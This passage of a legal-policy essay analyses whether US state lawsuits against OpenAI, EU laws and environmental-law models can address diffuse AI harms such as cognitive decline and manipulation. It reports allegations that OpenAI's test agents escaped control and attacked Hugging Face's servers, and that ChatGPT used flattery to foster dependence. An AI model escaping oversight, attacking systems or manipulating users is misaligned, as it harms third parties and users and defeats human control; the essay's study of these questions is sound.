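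The complaint has ten counts, meaning separate legal claims, and they treat the allegation very differently.

| Count | Cognitive decline in the count itself | Whose decline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair practices | Not named, but the count incorporates the general facts | Users in general |
| Unconscionable practices | Named | Users in general |
| Deceptive practices | Named as a danger OpenAI concealed | Children |
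| Unlawful collection of children's data | Not named | – |
| Negligence | Not named; the count refers to mental and emotional harm, violence and death | – |
| Gross negligence | Named as a danger requiring extra care | People in Florida |
| Defective design | Named | Teenagers |
| Failure to warn | Named | Teenagers |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Named | Minors |
| Public nuisance | Named | Residents, "particularly teens or adolescents" |

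Four of the counts tie the decline to children or teenagers, which makes tactical sense because a judge is less likely to blame a 14-year-old for choosing to let a machine do her thinking. An adult like Karin has to rely on the broader counts, which have their own problems. Unconscionability comes from contract law and, by the state's own account, requires both an absence of meaningful choice and unreasonable terms. Florida argues that OpenAI offers take-it-or-leave-it terms and misleads people about safety. Neither argument has much to do with whether users think less well than before.

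In the unfairness count, the Florida Attorney General recites the three conditions, and the general facts supply an argument for each. On cognitive decline, the state contends that consumers cannot avoid the danger because OpenAI does not warn them of it. If that is the only reason, a warning label would solve the problem. The parties will also dispute how to weigh the benefits. OpenAI told the Associated Press that, by its own figures, nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

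The nuisance count is about public health. Florida defines a public nuisance as an annoyance to the community or harm to public health, and alleges interference with the public's rights to health, safety and peace. It doesn't claim a public right to a population that can reason, or to reliable information. This is understandable, because judges already accept public health as a public right. But cognitive decline then has to count as a health problem, and Florida faces the question on which Karin lost, this time for the whole state. Population studies could perhaps replace the diagnosis she lacked.

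The complaint also touches on epistemic degradation. The state cites research that found some kind of error in about 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news, and it says Florida judges are receiving more filings with AI errors, such as citations of nonexistent cases. When a court system has to check whether the precedents cited to it are real, it has suffered something close to a societal harm. But Florida mainly uses these facts to show that OpenAI's advertising was false.

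These claims are all still allegations, and the reported rulings so far concern only which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, and Florida asked for it to be sent back, according to Breckenridge's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September that the judge had granted the request. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists that request as still under deliberation.

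According to Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, the state cited more tangible dangers in that emergency request, namely harm to minors and incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and hacked into other organisations' servers. A judge deciding whether to act within weeks looks for imminent danger, and a slow decline in critical thinking is hard to present as imminent.

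OpenAI may also attack the product liability counts by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product. It already makes that argument in private suits over the university shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If Florida's courts agreed, the design and warning counts would fail, and they contain two of the state's references to cognitive decline. The consumer protection and nuisance counts could still proceed because they don't require a product.

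### The suits that followed

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Montana, Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa, Kansas, Arkansas, West Virginia and Arizona. All of their attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Each state filed in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the lawsuits share lawyers and long identical passages.

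The states' main allegation is deception: that OpenAI claimed, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix found that most of the examples of harm are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as help with violence, encouragement of suicide and dangerous medical advice. Harm to critical thinking is included as a lesser item, alongside bad tax advice. The states also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent, which is close to gradual manipulation. This part of the cases probably has the best chance of establishing something new about diffuse harm, because it concerns a design decision that a company made and recorded.

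California's suit of 16 November has a different basis. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI, saying it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes and asking it to preserve the evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on nuisance. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that it was foreseeable, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

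California alleges a more traditional nuisance than Florida does. Courts have long treated a store of explosives in a town as a nuisance even before it explodes, because it endangers everyone nearby at once. California makes a similar argument about everyone with a computer connected to the internet. The danger is widespread, but the harm is not diffuse, because Hugging Face knows when the attack happened and whose agents carried it out. A victory for California would strengthen the argument that nuisance law applies to AI companies, but it would not settle whether that law covers a loss that nobody can date.

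The California Attorney General also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information". If that is true, the power to demand documents narrows the knowledge gap less in practice than in theory.

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought a case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Like the attorney general, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices, but they face an obstacle that he does not.

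Until 2004 almost anyone could sue under that law on behalf of the public. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property to the unfair practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court made this easier for organisations. It let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had diverted staff time to deal with the insurer's policy, so long as that time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. It is still hard for anyone but a public official to represent the public. Public Citizen and its allies could try the same argument, but their right to sue would rest on their own diverted staff time, even though their concern is the future of humanity.

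### Tobacco and opioids

Supporters of public enforcement often point to tobacco. For about forty years, smokers who sued cigarette companies almost always lost, largely because jurors blamed them for choosing to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general sued for the cost of treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. Because the state was suing to recover its own spending, the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Other states followed, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 of them an estimated $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. The other four states, including Mississippi and Florida, had already settled separately.

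The tobacco cases are weaker precedent for public nuisance claims than their fame suggests. Because the companies settled, few judges decided whether selling cigarettes was a public nuisance, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed that part of the state's case in 1997. The states had also lost money themselves because they paid smokers' medical bills. Florida now alleges that ChatGPT has imposed severe economic costs on it, but states have no comparable bills for a decline in critical thinking.

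Florida's own tobacco case suggests that a state may have to identify victims when it asks for damages. The Florida legislature had passed a law that let the state recover medical costs using statistics, without identifying the patients. In 1996 the Florida Supreme Court upheld most of the law but ruled that the state had to identify the patients, because the companies could not otherwise contest the link between smoking and particular illnesses. A state can ask for an injunction or a penalty without identifying victims, but Florida also asks for damages in several counts against OpenAI.

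In the opioid cases, the nuisance claims did reach the higher courts. An Oklahoma judge found in 2019 that Johnson & Johnson had caused a public nuisance by marketing opioid painkillers misleadingly, and ordered it to pay $465 million. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021. It held that the state's nuisance law had always dealt with crimes and with conflicts over property, and it gave three reasons for not extending it to products:

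- A public right concerns something indivisible that everyone shares, such as air, water or a road. Injuries to many individuals do not add up to one.
- A manufacturer does not control its product after selling it, so it cannot end the nuisance.
- A manufacturer could remain liable forever for how people use its goods.

Ohio's supreme court reached a similar result in 2024, in a case where two counties had won $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. The court ruled that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of a product. That ruling depends on the statute's wording and has little force elsewhere, but OpenAI can repeat the Oklahoma decision's argument in any state. Even so, manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion in opioid settlements across the country, much of it to end nuisance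 claims that they might have defeated.

### Whether nuisance law covers lawful products

The objection behind the Oklahoma ruling is that legislatures decide which products people may sell, product liability law deals with products that injure someone, and nuisance law was never meant to do either. Otherwise, a state that couldn't prove that a product was defective or that it injured a buyer could avoid both requirements by calling the same facts a nuisance. In a 1993 asbestos case, a federal appeals court warned that nuisance would become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatement*, also took the view in 2020 that such claims fit better under product liability law.

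Leslie Kendrick, an American scholar of tort law, defended the suits in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), partly as a fallback for problems that other institutions have failed to deal with. A lawful activity can still be a nuisance, as when a pig farm with every permit it needs makes a town unlivable. Some courts have extended the doctrine to products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it could poison children. The companies later settled for $305 million. California is therefore a more favourable state than most for its attorney general's suit against OpenAI.

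The point about control is much weaker for ChatGPT than it was for painkillers. Johnson & Johnson could not recall pills that patients had already swallowed. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers under its control, can change its behaviour for every user overnight, and has often done so. The company could therefore obey a court order to stop encouraging dependence. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, do not have this control, because anyone can then run a copy.

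The Oklahoma court's argument about the public right is stronger, at least for Florida's cognitive claim. If a million people each lose some ability to reason, the result looks like a million private injuries, as with the landowners along the stream. Public knowledge is more like the fish in the river, because everyone draws on it and nobody owns a share. A father who never uses a chatbot is still worse off when the pages about fever medicine become unreliable. Of the diffuse harms, damage to public knowledge therefore best fits the definition of a public nuisance, but Florida pleads it mostly as false advertising. However, no established line of cases recognises a public right to reliable information, and a company would answer such a claim with a free-speech defence. A state would also have to show how much of the decline that company caused.

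### The settlement with Meta

The closest precedent is social media. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation accusing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of designing its services to keep teenagers hooked. School districts also brought nuisance claims against Meta and other platforms. In 2024, a federal judge in California let most of those claims proceed, but a state judge in Los Angeles dismissed those before her.

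In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state, ending a trial over teenage addiction, and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Levy put the settlement at $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* credited the states' consumer protection approach with winning $942 million from Meta, without explaining the figure. The two sums may measure different things.

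Whatever the amount, the settlement makes it plausible that the states can get OpenAI to change how ChatGPT behaves towards teenagers. They may never have to prove that ChatGPT damages anyone's thinking, because a company facing suits in nine or more states has good reason to settle before a judge decides. Users would benefit from the changes, but no court would have ruled that the public has a protected interest in its ability to reason.

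The officials who negotiate a settlement also choose which harms to pursue and how to spend the money. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the states put less than 4 per cent of their tobacco payments between 2000 and 2005 into tobacco control. A settlement binds only the companies that sign it. Meta's new safety measures did not apply to its competitors, and Meta soon urged them to adopt similar ones.

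## The view that AI and platform regulation already protects society as a whole

People who think existing regulation is enough argue that a statute binds a whole industry and can do so before anyone gets hurt, whereas the settlement with Meta bound only Meta. A fire inspector, for example, can penalise a hotel for a locked emergency exit even if the building has never caught fire. Supporters of this view add that recent European statutes list society itself among the things to protect. A regulator can enforce such a statute without identifying a victim, and without a judge having to decide whether reliable information is a public right.

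This argument relies mainly on two EU laws. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on the makers and users of other systems. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 governs online platforms and search engines. How much these laws cover depends on how serious a harm must be to count and who must suffer it.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. An authority must establish four things:

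- someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system
- the system employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently
- significant harm to a person or a group follows, or is reasonably likely to

The maximum fine for a practice the AI Act prohibits is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main guide to the wording of the prohibitions is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025).

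In some ways the ban suits diffuse harm well. An authority can act before harm occurs and needn't prove that anyone meant to manipulate. The guidelines extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, even if their makers didn't intend it. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions "harms that may be accumulated over time". In judging whether harm is significant, the Commission would consider cumulative effects, how long they last and how many people they affect.

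But the Commission also wrote that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case", which makes it very hard to add up small harms across people. The recital most naturally describes harms that accumulate for one person, such as a user whose total loss may become significant if an assistant costs her a little money every day for a year. An assistant that costs each of a million users a little money once has no significant effect on any of them.

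The Act's wording allows a broader reading than the guidelines give it. It refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", and a group's total loss can be significant even when each member loses very little. The guidelines don't bind judges, so the Court of Justice could adopt the broader reading. However, the Commission argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violating them carries the highest fines in the Act.

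The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types that count, and adds that broader societal harm may accompany them. Societal harm such as worse public debate could therefore make a case more serious, but it probably couldn't support one alone.

Under the guidelines, the distortion of behaviour must also be more than minor, and persuasion that is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide does not count. The ban could cover one of their examples, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with a risk of suicide. It would not cover another, a companion whose human-like design makes it more engaging but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The user who quit her choir falls somewhere between the two, and an authority would need evidence of how the app had affected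 her or people like her.

The father who found contradictory pages about fever medicine gets less help. According to the guidelines, a system that invents facts by accident may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if its maker has warned users and taken precautions. The Commission makes an exception for sensitive contexts such as health, but the exception applies to systems meant for or deployed in those contexts, and the father was reading ordinary web pages.

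Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority applying it must show a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but doesn't have to show that the system weakened anyone's ability to make an informed decision. One example in the guidelines is a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing, with possible consequences including "reduced cognitive capacities" and poor results at school. This is the closest the ban comes to covering skill erosion. Karin, the hotel manager, belongs to none of the protected groups, and the Commission says that loneliness alone doesn't make someone vulnerable in this sense.

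The Commission looks beyond the immediate victims of exploitation. It mentions healthcare costs and lower productivity as possible results of harming children, and social polarisation as a result of feeding misinformation to vulnerable groups. But these wider harms count only if they result from exploiting someone's vulnerability.

In the doctoral thesis *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) argues that the EU's ban misses many manipulative practices because it depends on mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will. This criticism is persuasive because the legal test is whether someone would otherwise have made a different decision, while gradual manipulation may change the preferences they use to decide. The same problem arose with Feinberg's baseline.

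### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation added two prohibitions to Article 5, applicable from 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard (2026), listed a ban on explicit deepfakes among the main changes. A sexual deepfake clearly injures the person whose face appears in it, so this amendment does little for harms without victims.

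The Omnibus also delayed rules that could help with aggregate disempowerment. The Act treats some systems as "high-risk", including many that decide who receives essential public benefits, and organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. Such a rule could keep someone in the town's housing office who can overrule the software. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that the deadlines for high-risk systems had moved to 2027 and 2028, and that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, had gained a larger enforcement role.

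About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced a case under Article 5, and described supervision as highly fragmented. National authorities handle most of the enforcement. Anyone may complain to them, but a complaint does not oblige them to find a breach. It is therefore still unclear whether an authority would try to add up small harms.

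### Systemic risk

The strongest textual support for this view is the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The definition covers foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", provided that the harm can spread widely, and it does not require any individual to suffer a loss. Examples in Recital 110 include damage to democratic processes and the spread of false content.

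*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 documents, selected from 1,781, and sorts the risks they discuss into 13 categories. These include the erosion of democracy, large-scale influence on how people acquire knowledge, the concentration of power, and irreversible changes to social structures. According to the paper, systemic risks rarely have one source and tend to build up gradually. The review describes scholars' concerns without assessing whether they are right, but it suggests that Article 3(65) is at least broad enough to include epistemic degradation and aggregate disempowerment.

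However, the definition covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Much skill erosion comes from ordinary capabilities, so it falls outside the definition. The trainee surveyor never learned to write reports because his software wrote them well enough, and a cheap model from two years earlier might have had the same effect.

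Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Meta declined to sign it. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". The Code describes the last as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

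This describes societal harm much better than Article 5 does, because it covers beliefs as well as behaviour and requires no minimum loss per person. The Code also lists public mental health, democratic processes and the concentration of power among the matters a developer should consider.

However, the Code requires a procedure in which a developer identifies the risk, tests the model, decides how much risk is acceptable and explains its decision. The AI Office can challenge the result, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the underlying duties in the Act. But the word "strategic" suits an influence campaign better than an assistant that leans slightly towards one opinion because of its training data. The Code also does not specify how much worse a population's reasoning may become before the risk is unacceptable.

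### Civic discourse

The DSA has gone further in practice. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks their services create. These include negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", on public health and on fundamental rights, including consumer protection. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable and effective measures against these risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

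An early case shows how regulation can work without a user having to prove addiction or a court having to assess damages. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without properly assessing whether they were addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended them within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

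Cases about public debate have been harder. In December 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok handled risks to elections, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential vote. A regulator can examine whether the company looked for and responded to coordinated manipulation, but would find it harder to determine how much TikTok's recommendations changed the quality of Romanian debate. A year later the Commission fined X €120 million over a misleading verification badge, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data, which the Act covers under separate duties.

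Article 34 also covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. An assistant built into such a service may be covered by that service's risk assessment. A separate companion app that talks privately to each user is harder to bring under the article, because the law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public.

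### The Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close part of this gap. The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026, and Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid traders of any size to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. For widespread breaches across the EU, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

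Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 10 does not require significant harm. A regulator would not have to find a user who became ill before examining the design of the companion app that answers every goodbye with another question. The proposal also contains rules on addictive design. But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a commentary published the same day, left open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they use AI agents.

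The proposal is narrower in places than the Commission's preparatory work. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the preferred option in the impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which is missing from the article on advertising. The law would also protect people as consumers, so it may not cover someone who has bought nothing but whose view of immigration changes a little after a year of conversations with an assistant.

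### The American frontier laws

California and New York have passed laws about the most advanced AI models, but with a very different kind of harm in mind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from "a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

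- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law close to California's.

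Slow harm cannot meet these definitions, however large it becomes. If ten million people each lost some ability to check a fact, the loss would involve no deaths, no property damage and no single incident. Even if California lowered its thresholds from 50 people to one and from $1 billion to $1,000, the law still wouldn't cover Karin's decline.

Legislators intended these laws for disasters, so the argument that regulation already protects society applies mainly to Europe. In the United States, protection against harms that build up slowly depends much more on the consumer protection and nuisance suits that attorneys general bring.

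### A nudge to 50 million users

Suppose 50 million people in the EU ask the same assistant which electricity supplier to choose. Its advice would normally lead 20 per cent of them to one company. The developer slightly changes the order and tone of the advice, and 22 per cent choose that company, which charges €15 a year more than its best competitor.

The company's customers among these users rise from 10 million to 11 million. The additional million lose a total of €15 million a year, but nobody can identify them. If the nudge drove no one away from the company, each of its 11 million customers has on average a one-in-eleven chance of having chosen it because of the nudge.

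Now suppose the assistant also describes a planned road toll slightly more favourably, and support among its users rises from 49 to 51 per cent. Again, a million people have changed their answer. This time none of them has lost money, but a majority of users now supports the toll.

Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority might well find that the hidden steering was a manipulative technique. It would then have to show a material distortion, even though 98 per cent of users would have made the same choice anyway. The European Commission asks how a technique affects the average individual in the targeted group, and here that individual is hardly affected. A loss of €15 isn't a significant harm either. If the assistant used the same technique for insurance, phone contracts and 18 other purchases, a user could lose €300 a year, and the recital on accumulated harm would become relevant. That recital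 doesn't help in the road toll case, because holding a different opinion is not in itself a physical, psychological or financial harm. Article 5(1)(b) applies only if the developer exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities.

The DSA deals with the example much better. If the assistant belongs to a designated search engine or platform, the company should assess both nudges, one as a risk to consumer protection and the other as a risk to civic discourse. A regulator could demand the company's test results and see the two-point shift that no individual user could detect. It would then have to persuade a court that a two-point shift is too large, and the Act sets no numerical limit.

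| Law | Nudge towards a supplier | Nudge towards an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Fails because the effect on each user is too small | Fails because no listed type of harm occurs |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Probably fails because the trick needs no advanced model | Covered if deliberate, but only as a risk to assess and reduce |
| DSA, Article 34 | Covered on designated services, with no limit on the permitted effect | Covered on designated services, with no limit on the permitted effect |
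| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Probably covered if the steering counts as manipulative interface design | Fails because there is no purchase |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Fails because there is no catastrophic incident | Fails because there is no catastrophic incident |

The reason for the nudge also matters. If the electricity company had secretly paid for it, EU consumer law would already forbid the assistant from presenting paid search results as neutral. If a campaign group had paid for the warmer words about the toll, the EU's rules on political advertising might apply. The hardest case is a slight preference that nobody paid for and that may be unintentional.

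### The Swedish analysis

*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), written by trade policy adviser Heidi Lund for Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reaches a similar conclusion about European law as a whole. It argues that EU rules mainly deal with technical faults, illegal content and harm to identifiable individuals, and so miss the combined effects of lawful AI systems on what people know, how they think and how they behave. In Lund's example, which resembles the nudge, one recommendation does no harm, but a million recommendations pushing a population in the same direction may.

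She credits the DSA with recognising systemic risks, but finds that it lacks enforceable thresholds for acting against a gradual decline that involves nothing illegal. She also notes that market surveillance authorities supervise products and other regulators supervise platforms, but no authority has a clear mandate to protect people's ability to think for themselves. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, also found gaps, using a much rougher method. It scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies from 0 to 3 on how well they dealt with 29 kinds of risk. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed, though another scorer might have given different marks.

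Lund goes too far when she writes in a footnote that the duties on general-purpose models do not address behavioural influence on users, since the Code of Practice makes harmful manipulation one of its four mandatory risks. She is more convincing when she says that labelling AI-generated content, which the AI Act requires in some cases, doesn't stop it from spreading.

Kommerskollegium found this gap but does not propose new legislation to close it. It wants authorities to treat recommendation systems and addictive design as central risks under the DSA, to apply the AI Act's bans consistently, and to get better access to companies' data. In an interview published with the analysis, Kommerskollegium's adviser called stronger enforcement essential.

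Some of this can be done without a new law. The DSA allows the Commission to issue guidelines on particular risks, as the Commission did for elections in 2024. It could also issue guidelines on lawful influence on opinions and specify what size of effect a company must look for. It could revise its guidelines on Article 5 so that a small loss to each of many people may count as significant harm to a group.

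Other parts of Lund's proposal seem to need the legislation she avoids. She suggests that AI rules could require companies to assess behavioural risks before putting AI-enabled goods and services on the market, and that legislative frameworks should recognise collective societal risk as a separate category. Guidelines that interpret a statutory duty can't create one for companies the statute leaves out. Her comparison with chemicals also suggests a need for legislation. Early European rules dealt with individual substances and missed the effects of repeated exposure to many of them, and the EU responded by passing a new regulation.

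## The view that society needs its own legal interest, as the environment has

Smuha compared AI with pollution in general five years before Lund drew lessons from chemicals law. Factory smoke drifts from one city to the next, each day's emissions do little damage, and years may pass before anyone falls ill. If the law had relied on sick neighbours to sue, most pollution would have gone unchallenged. European legislators instead treated a clean environment as an interest of society, and gave authorities and citizens ways to defend it without proving that the pollution had hurt them. Smuha wants the EU to do the same for interests such as democracy, equality and the rule of law.

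The AI Act and the DSA already mention society, but mostly as something companies must consider when they assess their own risks. Smuha's proposal would let outsiders read the assessment, comment on it and go to court over it.

Environmental law also began without its own legal basis in the EU's treaties. The first European directives on pollution relied on the power to remove obstacles to trade between member states, and the treaties gained a chapter on the environment only in 1987. The AI Act rests mainly on the same trade power, now Article 114, as does the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended it. Smuha was unsure whether that power covers societal harms that have little to do with trade. If it doesn't, adding a new treaty article would require the consent of all 27 member states.

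### Three mechanisms from environmental law

The first mechanism is public oversight, and its main tool is the environmental impact assessment. Under an EU directive dating from 1985, a company that wants to build a large waste incinerator must first describe the likely effects on air, water and wildlife, including their combined effect with other plants nearby. The public can read the report and comment. The authority must take the comments into account and give reasons for its decision, but it may still approve the incinerator.

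In Smuha's version for AI, a public body would assess a system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before designing or buying it. The body would publish the assessment, invite comments, and let independent auditors check the system once it is in use.

The second mechanism is public monitoring. The European Environment Agency collects and publishes measurements from national authorities, but has no power to punish anyone. Its work shows how the size of a harm can be estimated even if nobody can identify the victims. The agency attributed about 239,000 deaths in the EU in 2022 to fine-particle pollution above the level that the World Health Organization recommends. It combined pollution readings with population figures and research on how much a given dose raises the risk of dying.

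The third consists of procedural rights, which come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty named after the Danish city where countries signed it. It has three parts:

- Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason.
- The public may take part in decisions such as permits for large plants.
- Members of the public may challenge decisions in court if an authority ignored the first two rights or broke environmental law.

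Smuha describes all three rights as open to every member of society without proof of personal harm. This is accurate for access to information but overstates access to the courts, because the treaty lets countries set conditions on who may sue. In practice, the right to sue belongs mainly to environmental organisations, and a 2019 comparison found that even they had broad access to the courts in only 13 of the 28 countries then in the EU.

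Organisations that have access to the courts can challenge quite technical decisions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German association, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, must be able to contest the approval of software in Volkswagen diesel cars that reduced exhaust cleaning in cold or hot weather. The association hadn't bought one of the cars or been harmed by the fumes from any particular one. An equivalent rule for AI would let a civil liberties group challenge a regulator's decision to leave an AI assistant on the market.

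### How much of this the AI Act adopted

Smuha wrote in 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft. She welcomed its public enforcement but thought it left this entirely to national authorities and gave society no role. The final Act addresses some of her criticisms.

| What Smuha found lacking in the draft | The final Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published impact assessments | Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess effects on fundamental rights; public authorities generally publish a summary |
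| A chance for the public to comment | No duty to invite comments |
| A right to complain to the authority | Article 85 gives it to any person or organisation |
| A right to go to court without personal harm | No general right, but approved consumer organisations can seek injunctions |
| A body that monitors effects on society | None with that task |
| Attention to cumulative effects when adding high-risk systems | The test is still harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |

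Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, these organizations must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then send this assessment to the national authority.

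In the town that let software make the first decision on applications, the housing office and the bank would each have to write an assessment under Article 27, but the largest employer, as an ordinary private company, would not. Nobody would have to assess the combined effect on residents of all three relying on software, whereas the incinerator's owner has to consider the plants next door. Article 27 therefore requires something like an environmental assessment, but without the part that covers cumulative effects.

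The delay to the high-risk rules also postpones Article 27. It will apply to systems like these from 2 December 2027, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups that opposed the amendments. Systems already on the market by then may escape the rules unless someone substantially modifies them, and public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The amended Act also lets an organisation refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same analysis. EDRi fears that some organisations will substitute that assessment for the one Article 27 requires, and says that data protection assessments concentrate on data security in practice. Such an assessment would barely cover whether anyone at the housing office can still overrule the software.

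The right to complain is a clearer gain. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, note that the 2021 draft did not include it. They describe it as a right for people or groups whose own rights a system has infringed, but Article 85 covers anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act. A tenants' charity could complain about the housing office without having applied for a flat.

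However, the authority only has to take the complaint into account. The GDPR lets a person sue a data protection authority that ignores her complaint, but the AI Act contains no such right. The closest thing to Aarhus's access to justice is an EU directive that lets approved consumer organisations ask a court to stop breaches of listed laws, now including the AI Act, without proving that any consumer lost anything. This solves the problem of having no identifiable victim, but only for consumers and only when a company has broken one of the Act's rules, so the directive can't be used against a lawful assistant that slowly makes a population worse at checking facts.

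### How a diffuse harm reached the courts

Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, asked a court to order the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. It won in 2015 and again on appeal, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order.

The court relied on the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the right to respect for private and family life in Article 8. It rejected the government's argument that these rights protect individuals and not society as a whole. The court held that a state must protect its population from a real danger even if the danger will take decades to materialise and nobody can say whom it will harm.

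Urgenda, a foundation, had no life or family of its own to protect, but Dutch law allows foundations to sue on behalf of people with similar interests. The court held that residents' interests in a safe climate were similar enough to combine in one claim, and cited the Aarhus Convention in support.

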